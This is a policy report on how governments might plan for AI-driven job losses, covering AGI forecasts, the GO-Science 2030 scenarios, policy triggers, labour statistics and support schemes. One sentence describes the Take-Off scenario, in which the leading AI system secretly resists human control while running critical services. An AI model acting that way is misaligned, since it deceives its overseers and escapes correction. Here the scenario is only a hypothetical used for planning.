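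Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did much better during practice, but once they lost access to it they scored 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the harm. The experiment covered only a few sessions, so it doesn't show how much skill people would lose over years. Even so, a hospital that plans to rely on its doctors when its computers fail would be wise to check that the doctors still get enough practice.

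### Companions on screens and in rooms

Many people already talk to chatbots for company. In a 2025 survey of American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a group that advises families on technology, 72% had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. The survey defined AI companions broadly, so regular use does not necessarily mean that a teenager treats the AI as a friend.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found in experiments that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness in the short term about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. In a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that those who used a chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The cases of psychosis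 described earlier are more serious, and average results can miss them.

People might become more attached to an AI that has a body, because a robot could sit beside its owner, touch her hand or help her out of a chair. Perlo and colleagues worry that constant contact with such machines could foster unhealthy relationships. The best test so far used Paro, a robot seal that moves and responds to touch. In a 2017 study of 415 people with dementia in Australian care homes, Wendy Moyle and colleagues compared Paro with an identical seal whose electronics were switched off, and with ordinary care. Residents paid more attention and talked more to the working robot than to the switched-off one, but it was clearly better for their mood only when compared with ordinary care, so much of the comfort may have come from having something soft to hold.

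No comparable trial has tested a robot that holds a conversation and remembers its owner for years. Such a robot would also be unusually well placed to persuade its owner, because it would speak to them every day and could renew an effect before it faded. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the topics that still need research.

### Will the public accept it?

The resistance that Jedlička expects has begun in some places. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Another 10% were more excited than concerned.

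Data centres give this unease a local target, since neighbours can object to their noise, water use and effect on electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks such disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. The totals include both delayed and cancelled projects, and a few very large ones can account for much of the value. Many opponents would presumably fight any large, noisy building that raised their bills, whether or not it was used for AI.

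Many people distrust driverless vehicles, and some have attacked them. In a 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association, 61% of drivers said they would be afraid to ride in one, and 13% said they would trust one. A crowd in San Francisco burned a Waymo car in February 2024, and protesters in Los Angeles burned several more in June 2025. The Los Angeles protests were against immigration raids, so they are poor evidence of hostility to AI. Waymo's paid rides kept rising over this period, perhaps because some people who fear the cars still use them, or because a minority of enthusiasts provides enough demand.

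AI has also become an election issue, often because of its costs. In November 2025 Democrats won two seats by wide margins on the commission that regulates Georgia's electricity companies, after a campaign about rising bills and data centres' demand for power. Ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, technology investors put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, which backs candidates who favour light regulation, and Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. The spending shows that donors expect AI policy to depend on elections, but not that many voters rank AI above prices or health care.

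Opposition could slow physical deployment even where the machines work well, and may be much stronger in some countries than in others. Job losses, fear of surveillance and the dispute over AI rights could also unite people who otherwise agree on little. If Jedlička is right about expectations, this could happen before most of the job losses. A government that reassures the public with promises it cannot keep would then add to the distrust.

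## How can a government plan when forecasts disagree?

Experts disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). As recently as December 2025, he thought it could be five to ten years away. An expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in spring 2026 gave a median date of 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century, according to Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026). The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October, and 22% said that AGI already existed while 4% said that nobody could ever build it, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll was small and online, so the percentages are rough.

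Definitions explain part of the spread. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had in mind a system that outperforms a top-tenth specialist at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). That sounds at least as demanding, so his definition can't account for a gap of two decades. Small changes of wording also matter. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Lee notes that the latest State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it.

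A minister could instead ask which forecasters have been right so far. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. What the leaders expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. This is a good reason to take forecasts of fast progress seriously, but the comparison covers a brief period of rapid progress in what AI can do and provides little evidence about jobs.

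Forecasts also change with the news. In November, Inc. Russia reports, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% amid a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics, many of which outsiders had not yet checked. A ministry that planned around a single date would have to keep revising its plans.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggest treating AGI as defence planners treat an attack on Taiwan. The planners don't wait to agree on how likely it is, because it is plausible and serious enough to need a plan. (Language models wrote most of this RAND report's prose, and the researchers directed and checked it.)

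### Six uncertainties and five futures

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* applies this approach to British policy. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, which officials use to test their plans. GO-Science first chose the questions about AI that matter most and have the least certain answers. There are six:

- How capable will AI become?
- Who will control the best systems, and who will be able to afford them?
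- Will AI stay under human control, and how much harm will criminals and hostile states do with it?
- How widely will people use it, and how much will they let it do alone?
- Will it replace workers or help them?
- Will countries cooperate?

The first version, in 2023, had only five uncertainties, because it treated job losses as part of adoption. Each had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 possible futures. The team compared every outcome with every other and discarded combinations that made no sense, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Such voting probably favours striking futures over dull ones. The 2026 update also has five futures, all newly written. Many of the earlier themes return, but the themes of one future, Augmented Growth, are entirely new. GO-Science included them to balance risks with opportunities.

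The update scores each future from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. A high score for security means AI mostly behaves as intended and defences work.

| Future in 2030 | Capability | Access to AI | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
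| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Even a system with a capability score of 1 is better than today's systems. It writes nearly all code but still struggles with open-ended work. In the Slow Burn scenario, caution and legal worries limit its use. In Open Frontier, the same technology is cheap and available to everyone, including criminals, and firms in finance and professional services lay off junior staff.

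In the Augmented Growth scenario, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people still supervise it, many new jobs appear and unemployment stays stable. In Take-Off, the extreme scenario, AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task from 2029, and the leading system secretly resists human control while running critical services.

Even if Hassabis and the expert panel agreed on a date for AGI, a labour ministry would still not know how many people were going to need help. In the table, Slow Burn and Open Frontier have equally capable AI but different job losses, and the same is true of Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy.

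### Transformation Economy

Of the five scenarios, Transformation Economy probably poses the hardest economic problem for the British government. In it, AI matches the average person at most cognitive tasks from 2029 and can complete projects that would take an experienced worker a month or longer. Two American companies supply nearly everyone. An AI replacement costs much less than an employee, and competition from new firms built around AI pushes older ones to automate quickly.

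Unemployment rises to recession levels. Only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones, often with lower pay and less security. Firms hire almost no beginners but still want experienced experts, so nobody can replace those experts as they leave the workforce.

Robots spread later. They do some work in changing, real-world conditions but are uncommon outside industry, so jobs that need manual work or face-to-face contact are fairly safe, although manufacturing is starting to lose such jobs. GO-Science expects many displaced workers to move eventually into care, hospitality and construction at much lower wages. If large-scale automation of physical work arrives by 2040, which GO-Science thinks is increasingly likely, some of these workers could be displaced again.

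The economy barely benefits at first. People without wages spend less, which cancels almost all the growth AI would otherwise bring, and much of the profit goes abroad. Tax revenue from wages falls just as welfare spending rises. AI becomes the decisive issue in politics.

GO-Science puts no probability on any of the five futures and leaves out anything the UK government might do. It leaves out government action deliberately, because officials can't test a policy against a future that already includes it. This also makes the futures bleaker than they would probably be, because any government would respond if unemployment rose to recession levels. The lack of probabilities is harder to work around, since a Treasury official with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on each danger.

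The futures may also be set too late. Take-Off begins in 2029, but Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive in 2027.

### Testing an apprenticeship scheme

Suppose a government wants to help young people by paying employers to take on apprentices in accounts departments, insurance offices and law firms. Before launching the scheme, officials test it against each future.

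In Slow Burn, the subsidy works roughly as intended. AI takes over the most routine junior work and some firms respond by hiring fewer beginners, but the subsidy leads them to keep training people. The main risk is that the government pays firms that would have hired anyway, because most sectors lose few jobs.

Apprentices would do worse in Open Frontier. Some would qualify just as their employer cut the team, so they would need a certificate that other employers recognise. In Augmented Growth, firms are expanding and the subsidy is mostly unnecessary. The content of the training still matters, because GO-Science expects many workers in this future to depend on AI so heavily that they struggle when it fails. An apprentice who had learned to do the accounts without AI could still do them then.

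In Transformation Economy, the scheme would need major changes. AI is so much cheaper than a trainee that the subsidy would need to cover most of the wage, and most apprentices would have no job afterwards. A small scheme might still be worth its high cost per person in professions that will run short of experienced staff. A large one would draw thousands of people away from care or construction, where there would still be work. In Take-Off, office training does almost nothing to help people find work, because most people can only approve decisions they barely understand.

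The test suggests small yearly intakes, a widely recognised certificate and the freedom to move the money to other trades. It can also be used when the probabilities are unknown. Suppose (with invented figures) that the scheme has two yearly intakes, each costing £50 million, and that an intake brings benefits of £90 million if office jobs survive and £15 million if they don't. Over two years, the government gains £80 million if the jobs survive and loses £70 million if they don't, so the scheme is worth running only if the chance that they survive is above about 47%.

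If the government can cancel the second intake when office jobs start to disappear, it loses only £35 million in a bad future. The scheme then pays off if the chance of a good future is above 30%, so a minister who puts that chance at 35% and one who puts it at 60% can both support this version. But it works only if officials can tell within a year which future they are in.

### What should start a measure?

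A trigger is an observable event or value, fixed in advance, at which a prepared measure starts. To choose triggers, Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often confuse. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then firms build it into products and everyday work. Finally, it has measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

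Security measures should depend mainly on what AI models can do. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it yet. Governments therefore need access to models so they can test them before release. Sarma and colleagues think governments should plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines. Help for workers can depend on observed effects, such as falling employment or wages. If wage support started when a model passed an accountancy exam, the government might be paying for it years before any accountant lost a job. Support for research and for training specialists can continue whatever the forecasts, since stopping and restarting it with each new one is expensive.

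Deployment seems the natural trigger for rules on physical machines. For example, a licensing system for home robots could start once a certain number are in use.

Two of the triggers that Sarma and colleagues propose would lead planners to stop assuming slow progress: AI completing software projects of several weeks without help, and AI automating most of the work in AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests agreeing on a similar trigger, the point at which AI does 50% of the work of machine learning researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if each advance looks modest, officials may never see one that seems to require a response.

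Whether AI has reached the 50% figure depends on how it is measured. As described earlier, AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, yet the company's researchers told METR that they used it mainly as an assistant. The trigger would have gone off this spring by the first measure but might be years away by the second. A trigger therefore needs to specify the measure and who takes it, preferably someone outside the company.

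Sarma and colleagues are wary of triggers that start a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and beaten tests that researchers designed to last for years, and policy hardly changed. They think it is hard to judge in advance how much a threshold will matter, so crossing one should lead to a review. However, a minister can postpone a review. Automatic triggers seem reasonable for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as hiring extra job-centre staff.

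### False alarms and late alarms

A trigger for a rare event will often go off when the event isn't happening. Suppose that in any given year there is a 5% chance that a wave of AI job losses begins. A trigger based on office employment goes off in 90% of those years, but also in 10% of the others, because recessions and high interest rates reduce hiring too. Over 1,000 years, it would correctly signal 45 of the 50 waves and give 95 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

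Requiring a second, independent sign might cut the false alarms to 2% of ordinary years, but the trigger might then catch only 70% of the waves. It would signal 35 waves and give 19 false alarms, so most of its alarms would be real, but it would miss 15 waves instead of five. The figures are invented, but the same trade-off affects any trigger. A government could use the sensitive trigger to start a review and the strict one to start something expensive, such as a long extension of unemployment benefits.

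The United States already has an automatic trigger of this kind, and its history shows that the rule for ending a measure matters too. The Extended Benefits programme adds weeks of unemployment pay when a state's unemployment rate is high enough and, usually, well above its level in the previous two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment in many states stayed high but stopped rising, so they were about to lose the extra weeks while jobs were still scarce. Congress then let states compare their rates with an earlier year. A slow wave of AI job losses could cause the same problem.

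Other triggers go off too late. In Transformation Economy, large job losses begin in 2029 and unemployment reaches recession levels by 2030. If a wage-support scheme takes two years to legislate and build, a government that starts work when unemployment rises will make the first payments in 2031 or later. A trigger that counted redundancies might not go off in the early stages, because the fall in young Americans' employment described earlier came from firms hiring fewer people.

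Sarma and colleagues propose building the scheme early and basing its start date on observed effects. It takes years of legislation and administration to make room in the budget, create places on retraining courses and set up benefits that people can keep when they change jobs. They also warn that if AI automated a broad range of office work at once, retraining might fail however early it was ready, because comparable jobs might not appear.

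### What can wait?

Governments can't prepare for everything now, and officials will know more next year. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an extreme argument for waiting, that people should ensure very advanced AI is safe and then let it solve the other problems. They partly agree. If AI will soon speed up the search for new medicines, for instance, spending more now on searching without it achieves little. But they argue that some problems will arrive before AI can help, and that some options will no longer be available.

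One such problem is that a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. A better adviser would then come too late, because the group would control it. Early decisions can also set lasting precedents. Countries are forming norms on autonomous weapons now, and the last significant treaty on the use of outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. People and institutions also need time to prepare, since a treaty can take years to negotiate and a minister who has never thought about AI will not master it in the first week of a crisis.

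The least obvious option is to make a deal while nobody knows who will develop superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the US and China could agree now that whichever of them does so will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They would need to agree beforehand because the winner would have no reason to share. A guaranteed 20% of an enormous fortune is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of all of it, because the first fifth makes far more difference than the last.

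An agreement between countries to share the gains from AI works only if both sides are unsure who will come out ahead and trust each other to keep their promises. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that making such promises credible is very hard. Britain also has less to offer, because it is unlikely to come out ahead. An agreement within a country looks more achievable. Few office workers know whether their job will survive, so a law on sharing the gains might attract wider support now than it would once people know who has benefited.

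Most governments can plan by asking which choices they would lose by waiting a year. They can wait to decide which occupations to retrain people for and where to set the permanent level of income support. Collecting data is urgent, because nobody can survey the workplaces of 2026 in 2029. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that staff working on sensitive subjects in the US and UK can't easily use AI models that are available to the public. If so, giving civil servants access to the best AI tools is also urgent, because new procurement rules and training take time.

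MacAskill and Moorhouse say that much of this preparation costs little if it turns out to be unnecessary, and compare it to buying home insurance before there is smoke. Sarma and colleagues point out that this reasoning can justify almost any precaution. Rules that arrive too early may favour large companies, which can afford to comply, and nobody can count the inventions that the rules prevented. The precedents argument also applies to bad rules, which might last 60 years too. Capability-based planning, which builds general abilities that would help in many kinds of crisis, is less exposed to this risk.

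Hassabis told an interviewer that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation" and argued against writing rules before people understand the technology better. He also expects AGI within three years, which is about as long as a major law can take to pass and come into force. His argument is strongest against detailed rules on how developers build models, and much weaker against collecting data or passing a law that stays dormant until needed, because neither requires officials to predict how the technology will develop.

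### Do departments use the scenarios?

Scenarios don't help if officials read them once and forget them. Sarma and colleagues say that decision-makers have often neglected forecasts, partly because forecasts don't show what difference their own choices would make. They add that, in their experience, planners rarely use forecasts unless senior officials require it. Similarly, a 2016 British government exercise called Cygnus found the country unready for a severe flu pandemic, but much of the work it called for was unfinished when Covid-19 arrived.

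By GO-Science's own account, departments across government have used its first set of scenarios to test policies, and the set is "in regular demand". GO-Science developed the set in 2023 but did not publish it until April 2025, by which time AI agents had begun to replace simple chatbots.

The best evidence comes from the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the scenarios for hospitals and care homes. Its officials interviewed clinicians, regulators and academics about whether the futures were believable, then revised them. The department used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, because it chose to assume that AI would be highly capable. A plan that relied on AI to shorten waiting lists would therefore not be tested against a future in which AI disappointed, or against Open Frontier, where cyberattacks are frequent and defences generally lag behind.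 The account of the project describes how officials built the scenarios but doesn't name a budget or policy that changed as a result.

GO-Science lists the Treasury, the Home Office and the ministries for education, health and defence among the departments that took part in the workshops for the new scenarios. It does not list the Department for Work and Pensions, which would have to support the unemployed in the Transformation Economy scenario.

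## How would a government know that disruption had begun?

A government would currently learn of a sharp rise in unemployment within weeks. But it could miss a slow fall in hiring in a few occupations for a year or longer, and it would struggle to show that AI had caused either. A trigger based on observed effects therefore depends on the quality of the statistics behind it.

### What official statistics cover, and how soon

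Beech (2026), a former Labor Department official, reviewed the main American data sources in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* and concluded that none of them can yet show whether AI is changing the labour market.

| Source | How soon | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefit claims | Weekly | People who don't or can't claim |
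| Household survey, which gives the unemployment rate | Monthly | People who have stopped looking for work, and reliable detail on single occupations |
| Survey of employers' payrolls | Monthly, then revised | Workers' ages and occupations |
| Survey of vacancies | Monthly | Occupations |
| Layoff notices | Before the layoff | Small employers, remote workers and contractors |
| Linked records of workers and employers | 4 to 6 months late | Occupations |
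| Tax records | 1 to 2 years late | Hours worked |
| Survey of firms' AI use | Every two weeks | How much firms use AI, and what happens to their staff |

Unemployment benefit claims are the quickest signal, but people who haven't worked recently usually can't claim. That excludes many new graduates, the group whose job prospects seem to be worsening first. Many workers who could claim don't know it, and Beech cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that in some years fewer than half of the unemployed filed a claim.

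Online job adverts appear daily and name the occupation, so they could reveal a fall in hiring sooner, but a 2024 analysis that Beech cites found that about a fifth were for jobs that employers never meant to fill. New York's legislature has passed a bill that would make larger employers disclose this in the advert, according to National Law Review's *Governor Hochul Re-Elected* (2026).

Early figures can also change a lot. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported that American employers added 29,000 jobs in September 2026, then raised the number to 60,000, as IndustryWeek's *October Jobs Report* (2026) describes. A month later it cut the number to 3,000, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*. If a government had set a trigger at fewer than 20,000 new jobs in a month, September would have met it, but officials would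 not have known until December.

Surveys also need people to answer them. Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) describes "plummeting response rates" at the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The problem has been worse in Britain, where the response rate of the Labour Force Survey fell below 20% in 2023 and the Office for National Statistics suspended the figures for several months.

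Britain has one quicker source of employment data than the United States. Employers send pay details to HMRC, the tax authority, each time they pay staff, so officials can publish the number of employees by age, industry and region within weeks. These records don't include occupations, so a fall in the number of trainee accountants would be hidden in a total that also includes receptionists and managers.

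### Why small groups are hard to watch

Suppose a survey reaches 1,000 young people who have office jobs or are looking for one, and 5% are unemployed. Another 1,000 people would give a slightly different rate by chance. The standard error, the usual measure of this variation, is the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.7 percentage points. Statisticians normally allow for about twice that in either direction, so the true rate is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%.

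If a survey samples 1,000 people in a group each month, its estimated rate might rise from 5% one month to 6% the next. Because both samples contain error, the margin of error on the change is about 2 points, twice the size of the rise. Even if nothing had changed, chance would produce a rise at least this big about 15% of the time. The survey would need roughly 4,000 people in the group every month to bring that margin down to one point. Combining twelve monthly samples would cut the margin on the rate itself to about 0.4 points, but the answer could come up to a year late.

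National surveys are much bigger, but most occupations are small. A survey of 50,000 workers would include only about 125 from an occupation that employs one worker in 400. Officials watching 100 such groups could expect about five to show a seemingly significant change in a month when nothing had happened. They could reduce these false alarms by choosing a few groups in advance or waiting for the same signal several months running, but they would then miss some changes or find them later. Private payroll records cover millions of workers, which nearly removes the problem of small samples, but only for the kinds of firms that buy the payroll service.

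### Was it AI?

If an insurer has 300 claims clerks, loses 30 a year, and stops replacing them because it has bought software that handles simple claims, it will have 210 clerks after three years. It will have laid nobody off, so it will have filed no layoff notice, and none of its clerks will have claimed benefits because of the software. The people it would have hired might be working in cafés, and the household survey would count them as employed. Beech notes that no American source can reliably identify firms that shrink this way.

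A company that lays people off may have several reasons and some choice about which to give. Blaming AI can impress investors, particularly if the real reason is that the company hired too many people. Not mentioning AI may avoid a fight with staff. In June 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees that AI would shrink its office workforce over the next few years. After the company announced 14,000 job cuts that October, he said they were not really driven by AI.

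Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, tracks the reasons American employers give for job cuts. According to Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, employers cited AI for 142,393 announced cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all announced cuts, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. Some of that rise may come from employers being more willing to name AI. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the cuts blamed on AI are less than 1% of all layoffs and dismissals.

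Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can mislead too. Semafor's *Debatable* cites a study by Ramp, a corporate payments company, which found that firms' workforces grew by 10.2% in the two years after they adopted AI. But firms that are already growing may be more likely to buy new software. A better test would match each adopter with a similar firm that had been growing at the same pace before the purchase, then compare their hiring afterward. According to Beech, American officials can't easily run that test because the Census Bureau has not linked its surveys of AI use to its records of who works where.

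### What employers said when New York asked

New York was the first state to ask employers whether automation contributed to mass layoffs. Since March 2025, its layoff notice form has included a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation", and an employer that ticks it must name the technology (National Law Review). A year later, more than 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had filed notices, and none had ticked the box, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Layoffs Test New York’s Ability to Track Job Losses* (2026).

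If AI had contributed to layoffs at one in five of those companies, about 32 would have ticked the box. The national share of 21% counts jobs, not companies, so a few big employers could account for much of it. But the fact that no company ticked the box suggests that many employers read the question narrowly or chose not to answer truthfully. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, blames the lack of clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

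The form also misses small layoffs. According to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*, New York requires notices from employers with at least 50 staff when they lay off 25 people or a third of the workforce at one site, while federal law generally applies to employers with 100 staff that lay off 50. The imaginary firm that halved its team of twenty will-writing clerks would not have to file under either law.

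Other states have gone further. A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 requires employers to state in layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI. California's SB 951, which takes effect in July 2027, will require employers to tell workers when AI causes mass layoffs, and the state will publish a quarterly summary. Giella also describes a bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require companies and federal agencies to report such layoffs to the Labor Department.

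The most ambitious proposal is New York's AI Labor Information Act, which the legislature passed in June 2026. According to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026), businesses with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded ones, would have to report each year how many people they had displaced or hired wholly or partly because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled. Firms that failed to report could pay up to $500 a day. In late August, according to the New York State Senate, supporters were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill.

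Under this bill, our insurer would have to report the 90 clerk jobs it left unfilled only if it judged that it would have filled them without the software. A manager who expected bad publicity could say that the insurer was handling fewer claims anyway, and an inspector would find that hard to disprove. The reports would probably be more useful for comparing industries and years than for establishing how many jobs AI had eliminated.

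### New bodies to collect the data

GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, which the Foundation for American Innovation published in December 2025, proposes a way to collect data without relying on employers to explain their decisions. The US Labor Department would obtain anonymised data on AI use from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and data on hiring and pay from companies such as ADP and LinkedIn, and link the two by occupation. The household survey would ask about AI use, a yearly business survey would ask about AI spending, and a voluntary committee of economists would publish regular forecasts.

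The proposal was for the AI Workforce Research Hub, which the White House had ordered in July 2025. In April 2026 an official told FedScoop (2026) that the hub would appear in "the coming months", but in August Beech still described it as planned. The department has meanwhile signed data-sharing agreements with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon. Its acting secretary, Keith Sonderling, explained to Axios that "the government does not have the data".

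In December a task force from the policy group Special Competitive Studies Project and the chipmaker Nvidia proposed a broader partnership to combine government, state, business and education data. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics would run the partnership, but that the plan has no confirmed government funding. Nvidia gains when firms buy more AI, which is a reason to have a public agency in charge.

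But public agencies also face political pressure. President Trump fired the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025 and accused her, without evidence, of rigging the figures. A new commissioner, Brett Matsumoto, took over in August 2026 after telling senators that science, not politics, must drive the bureau's decisions. Workers will doubt reassuring figures on AI if they think officials could lose their jobs for publishing bad news.

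Britain's AI Economics Institute is trying to combine confidential data from companies and AI laboratories with HMRC's tax records and business register, a plan its chair, Simon Johnson, supports, according to Head Topics' *UK AI Economics Institute Links Corporate Data with Tax Records*. Thirty companies, including BT, Rolls-Royce and LinkedIn, have agreed to share data on how they use AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption*. They volunteered, so they are probably keener on AI than a typical employer. The tax records cover employers that didn't volunteer but don't show which of them use AI, so the institute will also need a survey of ordinary firms.

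HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the institute another £23 million over three years, nearly £8 million a year. It also promises £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs and how Britain should prepare, though the two sums may overlap. In January 2026, ministers announced a separate AI and the Future of Work Unit, which brings departments together to track AI's effects on workers and advise on policy. The institute's money is a small part of the autumn budget's AI package, which techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) puts at more than £700 million. The AI Security Institute alone gets another £120 million.

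The British government also wants the country to adopt AI faster than any other in the G7, and the two departments behind the institute are leading that effort. A finding that adoption was reducing jobs for young people would embarrass them. A fixed publication timetable, like the one official statisticians follow, would make such a finding harder to delay.

### Data from the companies that sell AI

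AI developers can measure things that no survey can, such as how often people use a model to write contracts or code, and whether users hand over a whole task or ask for help with part of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data of this kind, which Anthropic publishes, in their study of young workers.

But the developers choose what to measure and publish, and they have an interest in the results. High usage attracts investors, while evidence that AI replaces workers attracts regulation and taxes. A developer could publish accurate figures and still mislead people by defining "help" broadly or leaving out an occupation with unfavorable results.

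Developers' usage data have gaps even when the developer is candid. Head Topics reports that published data generally exclude business accounts, which a firm would use to run software that replaced its claims clerks. Conversations also don't identify the user. Someone asking for a draft will might be a solicitor, a law student or a customer avoiding a solicitor's fee, and only the last takes work away from a law firm.

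Johnson says that no laboratory has refused his institute's requests so far. Voluntary access is a reasonable start, but a developer could withdraw it just as the data began to show harm. It would be safer to require developers by law to supply a few standard figures and to have an outside auditor check them. Governments can also compare the figures with surveys of workers, but surveys can be unreliable too. EconoTimes cites a May 2026 estimate that 45% of American workers used generative AI and an August estimate of 40.5%. Millions of people are unlikely to have stopped using it over the summer, so the difference probably comes mainly from sampling or method.

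### What should governments count for robots?

Robots are easier to count than software, but installation figures don't show how much the machines work. Governments could require operators to report how many hours their robots work and how many hours people spend supervising them. Many robots already record when they are running, so this would be a small burden for operators.

Injury counts also need to be compared with those hours. If two fleets of warehouse robots each hurt five people in a year, but one fleet worked a million hours and the other 100,000, the second has ten times the injury rate. Aviation regulators have long used flight hours in this way. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but there is no equivalent for robots in warehouses and care homes. A record of the injury rate among staff before the robots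 arrived would also be useful, because robots may take over the lifting that hurts people's backs.

The number of people replaced is the hardest figure to get, but output data would help. In the warehouse described at the start, the number of pickers fell from 300 to 120 after the robots arrived, but the company might also have lost a customer that year. Suppose it packed 30,000 parcels a day before and 20,000 after. At the original rate of 100 parcels a day per picker, it would have needed 200 pickers to handle 20,000 parcels without robots. By this estimate, losing the customer eliminated 100 jobs and the robots eliminated 80.

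The split changes if the calculation starts with the robots. With robots, each picker handles about 167 parcels a day, so the old 30,000 parcels would have needed 180 pickers. The robots then account for 120 lost jobs and the customer for 60. Both answers are valid because the two causes act together, so a statistic should give the range of 80 to 120 jobs lost to robots. The range would not show which pickers had lost their jobs to a robot, but a labour ministry could use it to estimate roughly how much help to budget for. The employer would need to report only the number of parcels it handles and the hours worked by its robots and staff.

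## What could be done for people who lose their work?

Governments can slow the replacement of workers (which Brookings calls "brakes"), steer firms and workers towards jobs that AI is less likely to take ("steers"), support people who lose their jobs ("buffers"), or make livelihoods depend less on paid work ("shifts"). Buffers have the best evidence, mostly from studies of American factory workers who lost their jobs to imports. That evidence supports getting people back into work quickly, but it applies less well to a period when many kinds of office job shrink at the same time.

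### Brakes

Laws can slow the replacement of people while still letting firms use AI. The strictest reserve certain jobs for humans. In 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals, and legislators in other states have proposed similar protection for lorry drivers and media workers. Milder laws require a person to exercise judgement in sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer will pay for a treatment. California passed such a law in 2024, and Brookings notes that states with quite different politics have since done the same.

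Many of these laws mainly protect patients and customers, and save fewer jobs than they might seem to. Suppose 300 claims clerks each decide 20 claims a day. If software drafts the decisions and the law requires a clerk to approve each one, a clerk might approve 100 a day, so 60 clerks could do all the work.

Unions can negotiate limits on AI too, as Hollywood's screenwriters did after a long strike in 2023. But fewer than 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and Brookings found that the jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to be unionized.

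### What China's plan requires and what it only encourages

The General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an 18-point employment plan on 16 October 2026 and published it a week later. Press reports are inconsistent about whether it obliges companies to do anything. According to NDTV Profit's summary, companies "must" assess job losses and notify staff, but according to the article below it, employers are "encouraged" to give notice. A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *AI搶飯碗！陸開發AI新職缺 管控失業*, also describes a requirement at first and encouragement later.

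The Chinese text of the clause on the buffer period, reprinted by the technology news site IT之家, only encourages (鼓励) firms to explore setting up this period of notice and retraining. A firm that explores the idea and then drops it has still complied with the clause.

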